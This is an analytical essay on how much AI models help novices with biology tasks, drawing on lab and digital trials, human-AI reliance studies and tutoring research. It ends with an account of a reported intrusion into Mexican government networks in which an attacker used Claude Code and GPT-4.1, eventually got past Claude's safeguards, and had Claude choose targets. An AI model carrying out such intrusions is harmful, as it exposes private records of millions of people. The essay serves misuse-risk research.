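On Long-Form Virology, the internet group scored slightly higher than the group with models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups had the published paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants only had to understand the right source and didn't have to find it.

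If they are right, the paper and the models were substitutes on this task, so someone who had one would gain less from adding the other. The trial cannot confirm this, because no group attempted the task without the paper. The results also varied across the task's six parts. The group with models did better on one part and worse on three.

### Comparing the models' answers

Participants often had more than one answer and no reliable way to choose between them. According to an AI model's coding of their notes, they tried to verify the models' output in 83.1% of cases and expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust in 51.9%. The paper describes these figures as shares of participants, but they fit a total of 77 records (40 of 77 is 51.9%) better than any number out of 57 people. Presumably someone who worked on several benchmarks was counted once for each.

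The notes include examples of both situations in which a second model can leave a user little better off. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini on a practical point and had to settle it with outside research. Another felt reassured because the different models mostly gave similar answers, but that agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared because models often make the same mistakes.

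Participants were also overconfident, though those with models were somewhat less so. When people said they were 100% confident in an answer, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without were right about 35% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the models helped by catching mistakes. Corrections of a major error were an estimated 37 percentage points more common in responses written with models, though the 95% interval is wide, from 6 to 67. Participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help in only 12% of their ratings. The analysis doesn't separate cases where a second model corrected the first from cases where one model corrected the person.

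Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the trial, and the researchers added it to the available models. They found that this had no significant effect on the results, but only 11% of participants used it, so this is very weak evidence that the gains had levelled off. Participants submitted their best guess every half hour. On most benchmarks, the scores of people with models rose the longer they worked on a task, while the internet group's scores barely changed.

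### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues tested only digital work. The second trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

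The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself.

Participants received safety training and a short statement of each goal, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to work out the procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

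The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second group could switch between models or use several at once, and the companies' safety filters were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

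Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task. The differences come from the paper and are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | +4.2 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | +13.6 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6.3 |
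| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | +3.8 |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | −1.4 |

The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the rate without them, or more than doubling it.

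The largest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. However, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, which makes a significant result more likely to be due to chance. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts, compared with four for the internet group.

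### Why a gain on one task did not raise the total

Cell culture was already the easiest of the three core tasks. If the models had improved it by the same proportion and changed nothing else, the share completing the sequence would have risen from 6.6% to 8.2%, about one more person in a group of 76. Molecular cloning and virus production were the steps that most limited completion, and the models had little or no clear effect on either.

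Success on the hard tasks also clustered in the same people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so if virus production and cloning were independent, the overall completion rate would be roughly the product of their two rates. That predicts about two people completing the sequence in each group, but four and five did. The counts are small, but the pattern fits the earlier example of shared skill, in which help with three of five steps barely changed the share who finished.

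Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so its estimates are better tested in the next trial than used to override the main result.

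They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models than of the other group reached every step except the final one in molecular cloning. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. Even so, a separate analysis of each task estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further. People who were further along when the eight weeks ended might have finished with more time, and a determined person outside the trial would not have to stop then.

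### How the novices used the models

Participants with models wrote an average of 23 prompts a day. OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the text they received, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. Participants with models made fewer internet searches than those without, which suggests that the models replaced some searching.

Both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This ranking may understate how much AI helped overall, because participants who valued it might have named any of several models, while YouTube received all the credit for video. The ranking is still consistent with video giving novices something they could not easily get from text. The group with models kept watching videos, so the two kinds of help may have complemented each other.

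People who used the models more heavily did not succeed at cell culture significantly more often. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between amount of use and success, but the odds ratio was 1.39 per standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible. Amount of use is also hard to interpret because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help. Two-fifths of participants never uploaded a picture to a model, although photographs of cells or equipment might have led to better advice. People who uploaded more pictures did not do better at cell culture either.

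By the end, people with models considered them less helpful than they had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced that models would have helped.

### Forecasts and statistical power

Subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices in the internet group and 27% of those in the group with models would complete the core sequence. Both figures were far too high. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes the 15-point gain they expected. The interval for the risk ratio reaches 2.62, so it does not exclude the ratio of 2.25 that their predictions implied.

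The low completion rates also left the trial with little power to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required more than 300 people per group. The lack of a significant difference means that the models did not produce the very large gain many people expected, but they may still have had some effect.

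METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published five lessons from the trial, written by one of the people who ran it. Cost was less of an obstacle than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, between an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding people to run it was harder, since the work took four people more than a year.

The trial was also slow, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released. That does not work for models whose weights anyone can download, so METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse. It also advises companies to build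 safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

METR also points out that giving participants another model is easy once the trial has recruited them. This keeps the set of tools realistic and up to date. Measuring what the new model contributes is harder, because some participants would have to work without it.

### Why the two trials gave such different results

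*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is probably right, but the usual figures exaggerate the gap because the digital figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio and the laboratory figure, 1.42, is a risk ratio. The digital risk ratio is about 3.6. The digital gain averaged about 12 percentage points, and the gains on the five laboratory tasks averaged 5. The gain on cell culture alone was 13.6 points, slightly more than the digital average.

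A difference remains after these corrections. If the models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, about 23% of the laboratory group would have finished. Only 5.2% did, and the upper end of the 95% interval corresponds to about 17%.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys some of it better than text, which would fit the popularity of YouTube. They also suspect that novices lacked the background to notice bad advice or ask the right follow-up question. The benchmarks that make models look capable use questions that experts have already phrased well.

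In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor defence against misuse. They object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They write for SecureBio, which also helped run the digital trial.

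The laboratory trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher, which surprised the researchers because sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye are standard examples of tacit knowledge. The trial's support is weaker for the harder tasks, because fewer than one in five in either group succeeded at virus production. Many of the capable beginners Jia and colleagues cite, such as biology students and school teams in engineering competitions, also had supervision that a person working in secret would lack.

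Another possibility is that the models were wrong too often. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. They looked at a planning stage of molecular cloning that people could complete entirely at a computer, where a language model should be most useful.

The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 people who reached this stage as choosing the correct materials, but many of them had also requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person used in their last attempt, only 33 had chosen correctly. Four of those 33 had picked an unsuitable method, which left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 completed the task.

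On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%), and hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. On the new count, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%). Planning errors stopped up to 31 people, and later problems stopped 17. Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed in the lab even with a good plan.

The reanalysis matters for combinations of tools because another tool might fix planning mistakes. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed molecular cloning, roughly a third of the whole group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned well may also have been more skilful at the bench. The reanalysis also covers only the group with models, so it can't show whether the internet group planned better. But it does place part of the bottleneck in planning rather than bench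 work, and planning is a digital step where a better model, a reliable checker or specialised software could help.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded requests better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks. The benchmark tests agents without human users, so it can show that the advice is getting better but not that a novice would succeed more often by following it.

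The chance to retry may also have narrowed the gap in the laboratory. People can usually tell when their cells have died, but they may never find out that they got a written question wrong. With eight weeks and unlimited attempts, people with only the internet could learn from their failures. In micropipetting, people with models typically needed five attempts and the internet group eight, although nearly the same share eventually succeeded. Extra attempts can partly make up for not having a model on a task like that, so a trial that allows many attempts will show less uplift in its final success rates. For someone with scarce materials or little time, needing three fewer attempts could matter more than the small difference in those rates.

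These explanations are compatible. The models gave some bad advice, novices could not always recognise it, and some of the work was difficult even with a good plan. The reanalysis is the best evidence on how much each contributed, but it covers only one part of one task.

### Trials with a single model or developer

Earlier trials usually tested one model at a time. In 2024 RAND had people plan a hypothetical attack, some with one of two language models and others with only the internet. Compared with the internet-only group, scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used the ordinary public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

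OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, and again neither result was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some biological training may benefit more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, and the larger gain for experts fits this.

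Los Alamos National Laboratory, which proposed recording errors at several points in a procedure, ran a pilot that tested ten novices on a harmless task in a real laboratory. Those with AI help tended to do better, but ten people are too few to establish a difference. Hong and colleagues' trial was 15 times as large and still could not reliably detect a doubling of the odds.

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the newer model's safety tests, covers planning exercises with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with model access averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. However, graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. In an earlier Anthropic trial, experts using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as experts without it on a virology planning task.

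Comparing these figures with those from the trials in which people had several models cannot show what the extra models add, because the people, the tasks, the scoring and the age of the models all differ. Anthropic's results do show that mid-2025 trials with novices are a poor guide to how much experts can now gain on written tasks. They do not show how much of that gain would carry over to laboratory work.

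### What the trials reveal about combined tools

Both large trials measured combined uplift, since each compared a set of several tools with the internet. This helps estimate the risk from everything on the market, because real users can also choose from several models. However, it doesn't show how the gain arose. In the digital trial, the published success rates would be the same whether one model produced all of the rise in accuracy or the novices needed a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

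Usage records don't measure how much each tool contributed to the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 33.5% of the messages in the digital trial, but it may have produced more or less than a third of the gain. Participants chose when to run Deep Research and may have saved it for the questions they found hardest. If so, simply comparing tasks done with and without it would understate its usefulness.

In both trials, participants with models could also search the internet, read papers and, in the laboratory, watch videos. Neither trial had a group with models but no internet, so nobody can tell from the results whether search and models strengthened each other or served the same purpose. The laboratory records hint at some of both, since participants seem to have replaced text searches with models but kept watching videos.

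A developer assessing one model therefore cannot tell from either trial whether that model substituted for the others or complemented them, and would need a factorial trial to find out.

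## The person who brings the tools together

In both biology trials, participants decided for themselves which tool to open, what to ask it and which answer to believe. They then had to apply that answer in the next step. A mistake at any of these points can cancel the benefit of an extra tool.

Suppose the footbridge builder would get 20 design decisions wrong, and adds a tool that could correct all of them. The builder thinks to use it on half of the 20, asks clearly enough to get the right answer 80% of the time, and believes that answer 70% of the time. The builder then copies the answer into the next step correctly 90% of the time and follows it when building 90% of the time. The tool therefore corrects about 4.5 decisions (20 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9). If its wrong answers also lead the builder to change three decisions that were right, the net gain is only about 1.5.

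### Choosing, asking and carrying results forward

People sometimes ignore a tool that is already in front of them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use AI on an assignment and gave each a logged-in ChatGPT account. About 30% of these students still did not use AI.

People who use AI tools differ in how well they prompt them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the results of 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. AI raters judged how far each person's prompts took account of what the model knew and could do. People with higher ratings got better replies, but skill at answering the questions did not predict better replies. The link between ratings and replies may not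 be causal, since a clear prompt can produce a better reply whether or not its writer considered what the model knew or could do.

A correct result can also be hard to build on. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students made a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users' games met more of the requirements, but most of that lead disappeared when everyone extended their own game without the agent. After adjusting for the quality of the first version, the researchers found that the agent users did worse on the extension. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a student who made an equally good first version with only the chatbot was probably a stronger programmer to begin with.

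People can fail at the last stage too, like the participants in the laboratory trial who had the right materials but used the wrong ones.

### Relying too much or too little

Deciding whether to believe an answer is by far the most studied of these jobs. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from the AI, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. In the invented figures below, working alone, the builder answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. When only the model is right, the builder follows it 60% of the time. When only the builder is right, the builder rejects the model's advice 70% of the time.

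| Out of 100 questions | With a good model | With a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 58 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 37 |
| Only the builder right | 10 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 3 |
| Score of the model alone | 80 | 95 |
| Score of the builder using the model | 75 | 82 |

With the first model, the builder loses 12 questions to under-reliance and three to over-reliance, scoring better than they would alone but worse than if they had copied every answer. Even a builder who caught all of the model's mistakes would score only 78 if under-reliance stayed the same. Switching to the better model raises the model's standalone score by 15 points but the builder's score by only about 7, because the builder rejects more right answers.

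Real experiments show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary), but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

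The result depended on which of the two was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

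Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The effect may also be partly arithmetic, since a person working with a much stronger AI has few of its mistakes to catch and many right answers to wrongly reject.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

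The update, *AutoAnalysis*, revises two findings from the 2024 analysis. In 2024, explanations from the AI made no significant difference to performance, but in *AutoAnalysis* they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing a task between the person and the AI was also associated with larger gains over people alone, and with better results relative to the stronger of the two. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments in which the researchers assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. These are associations across very different studies, but they fit the arithmetic of separate steps, since a person who hands over a whole step has fewer conflicting answers to judge.

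Riedl and Weidmann's results are more favourable to combining people and AI. People averaged 55.5% alone, while GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 39%. People working with GPT-4o scored higher than either people or GPT-4o alone. People with either model also improved on questions the model could not answer alone. Being able to converse with the model may explain some of these gains. When Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed older experiments in which people saw fixed advice and could not reply, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

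GPT-4o outscored Llama by 32 points when the models were tested alone, but by only about six points when people used them. An evaluator who looked only at standalone scores would therefore expect the better model to add about five times what it added for users. Both models date from 2024, though, and people may defer more readily to a current model with a better reputation.

Learning how an earlier decision turned out may help people rely on AI more sensibly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results in experiments that told participants whether they had been right. Most of the experiments didn't. People on a long project get some of this feedback as they work, but a flaw in a plan may stay hidden until much later.

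### What people learn from a tutor

An AI tutor can reduce a user's mistakes by building their skill. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Each of 194 students took one lesson with the tutor at home and another in class, and the order varied between groups. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to preliminary results in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024). They also spent less time on the AI lesson. The physics teachers had written detailed instructions for the tutor for each lesson, so the result does not show what a student would learn from an ordinary chatbot.

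*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. In the study, 13 AI tutors, built on ordinary language models and given two simple prompts, taught students for an hour for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Other students had a human tutor or watched unrelated videos. Among the 2,383 participants, those with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers out of 27. The average gain from AI tutors was within 1 point of the gain from human tutors, but on the verbal section alone, the data did not establish that the two were equivalent.

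These trials used AI to teach, but students may learn less when it can also do the work for them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with one of two GPT-4 chatbots or with neither. Students with the plain chatbot got 48% higher grades in practice, but on a later test without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot.

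The second chatbot gave hints but not answers. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, it raised practice grades by 127%, but its users did only as well on the test as students without AI. Their practice grades were therefore a poor guide to what they had learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 97 people played a game with AI and then without it, and those who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower afterwards.

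*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. In the second and best-controlled experiment, 585 people practised fractions, some with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who never had it.

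The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for answers:

| How people practised | Share of later problems solved without AI |
|---|---|
| Had AI and asked mainly for answers | 65% |
| Had AI and asked for hints or clarification | 76% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 89% |
| Never had AI | 77% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so this table does not prove that asking for answers caused the loss. The 89% for those who ignored the chatbot suggests that they differed from the others in ability or effort, although the groups' scores did not differ significantly on an easy test beforehand.

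Professionals learning a new tool showed a larger loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers completed two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Anthropic reports that developers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The widest gap was on finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's work. The assistant did not save significant time either. Scores ranged from 24% to 86% across six styles of use, and the highest came from people who had the AI write code and then worked to understand it. Those figures are very rough because there were only about four people per style.

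Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with ordinary chatbots. They gave 211 students 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI during that time scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. No students used AI on either test.

The experiments' results probably differ because people used the AI differently. The students in Contractor and Reyes's trial most often asked for explanations, and only 9% of AI users relied on it mainly to do the work. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% of people with the chatbot asked it mainly for answers. Contractor and Reyes also found that the gains faded for students who had the AI write their essays but lasted for those who used it as a tutor. The tasks may matter too, since reading an explanation can teach facts but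 is a poor substitute for practising fractions.

People may not learn more from a better model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between AI platforms or between versions of ChatGPT. Adding a different kind of teaching looks more promising. In *Chatgpt vs traditional pedagogy*, medical students with both ChatGPT and a lecture scored 2.7 marks higher than those with only ChatGPT, and about 1.5 higher than those with only the lecture. Every group had ChatGPT, a lecture or both, so the experiment cannot show whether the two were complements.

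### A tool that does the work and a tool that teaches

Whether a tutor is still worth having alongside an agent depends on what the agent leaves undone. These invented success rates show three possibilities for the footbridge:

| Task | Neither | Agent | Tutor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in the permit application | 10% | 80% | 50% | 85% |
| Producing a design too difficult for the builder | 5% | 50% | 10% | 70% |
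| Designing the bridge, then assembling it | 6% | 18% | 15% | 45% |

On the permit application, the tutor adds 40 percentage points when used alone but only 5 when the builder also has the agent. The two are substitutes, because the builder has little need to know how to fill in the form once the agent has done it.

With the difficult design, the tutor raises the success rate by 5 percentage points alone and by 20 with the agent. Tutoring hardly helps the builder produce a design, but it teaches the builder to recognise 80% of the agent's failures and ask for another attempt. If that attempt also works half the time, the success rate rises from 50% to 70%. A tool that does the work and a tool that teaches complement each other here because checking the work is easier to learn than doing it.

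In the last row, the agent raises the chance of a sound design from 0.3 to 0.9, and the tutor raises the chance of correct assembly from 0.2 to 0.5. Because the tools help with separate steps, they are complements when measured in percentage points, meaning that together they add more than the sum of what each adds alone.

That benefit shrinks if delegating one step keeps the builder from learning what the next one requires. Suppose a builder who never worked through the design has only a 0.3 chance of assembling the bridge, even with the tutor. Success with both tools then falls from 45% to 27%, which is what adding the separate gains predicts. The skill experiments make such a loss plausible, but none measured it across the steps of a real project.

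People may also not notice that they need the tutor. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI in Bastani and colleagues' experiment overestimated how much they had learned.

### Agents, novices and experts

A user's skill matters less when an agent can nearly finish the task alone. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming made better games with the chatbot, but not with the agent. Nearly all the agent users did well, which left little room for skill to make a difference. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and with stronger agents this should be true of more tasks.

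Students who knew more about programming still understood their code better, whichever tool they had used, and agent users understood theirs much less well than chatbot users. Most of the protein-design agents did worse without an expert's guidance, so skill also matters in deciding what an agent should do. An agent therefore reduces the need for skill most when the goal is easy to state and the result is easy to test.

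Studies of ordinary work mostly find that novices gain more than experts from AI. Shen and Tamkin cite this pattern in call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing. Riedl and Weidmann found that AI narrowed the spread in people's performance by 59%, partly because the strongest people had less room to improve. In Kenya, however, advice from GPT-4 helped small-business owners who were already doing well and made results worse for those who were not. Business advice is harder to check than a multiple-choice answer, so the stronger owners may have been better at judging which suggestions to follow.

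Nearly all of these studies compare one AI tool with none, and the results could be different for a second tool. A first good model gives a novice a lot of missing knowledge, but an expert is better able to notice when that model is wrong and a second one could help. So it is reasonable to expect novices to gain more from the first tool and experts more from later ones, though none of these studies tested this. The pattern would not hold for tools that take over a separate step, because the user does not have to choose between answers.

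### From harmless tasks to harmful projects

The findings on reliance are the most likely to apply to a harmful project, because they recur across very different tasks. They also fit the digital biology trial, in which novices often scored below the models they were using. Someone working in secret would have the same difficulty judging conflicting answers, and could not safely ask an expert which was right.

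The benefit of tutoring for dangerous laboratory work is more uncertain. The physics and GRE trials tested written answers after about an hour's teaching or a single lesson. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* is a meta-analysis of simulated surgery, which is closer to manual laboratory work. It found AI tutoring as good as expert teaching on one measure of performance and slightly better on another, though the evidence for the second result was weak. But a simulator that records a trainee's movements can give much more precise feedback than a chat model can give someone at a laboratory bench.

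The skill losses may matter less to an attacker than to a student, who eventually has to sit an exam without AI. An attacker needs the project to succeed only once and can keep using the tools throughout. Lost skill would matter if a later step had to happen away from the computer, or if a developer closed the attacker's account partway through. Liu and colleagues' participants faced a harmless version of an account closure when they lost their chatbot without warning. In the first experiment, they also skipped more problems than people who had never had it.

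It would be conjecture to conclude that blocking an account leaves an attacker worse off than someone who never had AI. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whatever they answered, so participants had less reason to persist than a determined attacker would. The attacker would also keep the plans and code already produced, and could switch to another model. A trial could test part of this by withdrawing one or all of the models halfway through a long, harmless laboratory project.

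## Known cases in which attackers used several AI tools

Some attackers already switch between models from different companies. In the best-documented case, the Israeli company Gambit Security reports that an intruder broke into Mexican government networks between December 2025 and February 2026 with the help of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using each for different tasks.

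### The Mexican government breach

Gambit published a first account in late February 2026 and a technical report in April. SOCRadar, a security vendor, summarised the technical report in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which lists nine organisations.

| Organisation | What Gambit says the attacker obtained |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records and 52 million directory records |
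| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records |
| Jalisco state | Records of 50,000 patients and 17,000 victims of domestic violence |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 supplier bids |
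| Tamaulipas state | Access to the system that manages staff accounts |
| Mexico City health department | Access to an email server |

The attacker also built a service that looked up taxpayers in live government databases, and used the data to forge tax certificates.

The attacker used Claude Code to run commands and GPT-4.1 to analyze data. Over 34 sessions, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, and Claude ran 5,317 commands in response. Gambit attributes roughly 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' systems to Claude. A custom program sent GPT-4.1 data from 305 of the tax authority's servers, and the model produced 2,597 reports on those servers. The attacker then gave the reports to Claude, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

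Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes much the same division of labour. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the intrusion at the Monterrey water utility, most of them AI-written scripts. It concluded that Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's models analysed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish.

None of these figures measures how much either model contributed to the result, because a report that nobody needed counts the same as one that led to a new database. Claude could probably have done at least some of GPT-4.1's reading. In Monterrey, Claude surveyed the utility's internal network, recognised one server as a link to industrial equipment and judged it an important target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment. Losing access to GPT-4.1 might therefore have slowed the attacker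 down without ending the operation. Losing Claude would probably have mattered more, unless another company's coding agent could have replaced it.

The Monterrey case also had a bottleneck at the server Claude had singled out. The two models worked well together elsewhere, but Claude tried and failed to get into this server, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever reached the industrial equipment. SOCRadar credits the utility's better maintenance and more careful handling of passwords for limiting the intrusion.

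### Where the accounts disagree

The most important disagreement for combined uplift is over what OpenAI's models did. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. A blanket refusal is hard to reconcile with 2,597 completed reports. OpenAI and Gambit could both be right if OpenAI meant requests made in ChatGPT and Gambit meant the attacker's use of GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's developer interface, but OpenAI's statement didn't distinguish between the two.

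Gambit's own description also changed. In February it said that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. By April it said that the attacker had used OpenAI's technology mainly to automate the analysis of server data. The attacker may well have done both, but these are different ways of combining models. Asking a second model about problems the first couldn't solve helps mainly if the two have different weaknesses. Having the second model analyze the data could help even if both had identical abilities, because they could work in parallel.

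Anthropic accepted more of Gambit's account. A representative told Claims Journal that the company had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative acknowledged that the attacker eventually got past Claude's safeguards, but said Claude still refused some requests during the campaign. Anthropic added that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had extra protection against misuse.

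Several of the supposed victims denied being breached. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said the attack had affected only federal networks. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the breach. But Gambit's April findings include a deep intrusion into Jalisco's systems. Mexican officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but did not say whether these were the same ones. An organisation that has lost data has reasons to deny it, and may also not know. The quantities in the table come from Gambit's reading of the attacker's files, and the agencies have not confirmed them.

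The reports agree on the overall picture but differ on other details. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) gave the early count of ten agencies and a financial institution. Live Science describes a small group of hackers, while SOCRadar describes a single operator. That difference would matter for estimating uplift, since one person doing the work of a team is a much larger gain than a team doing it somewhat faster.

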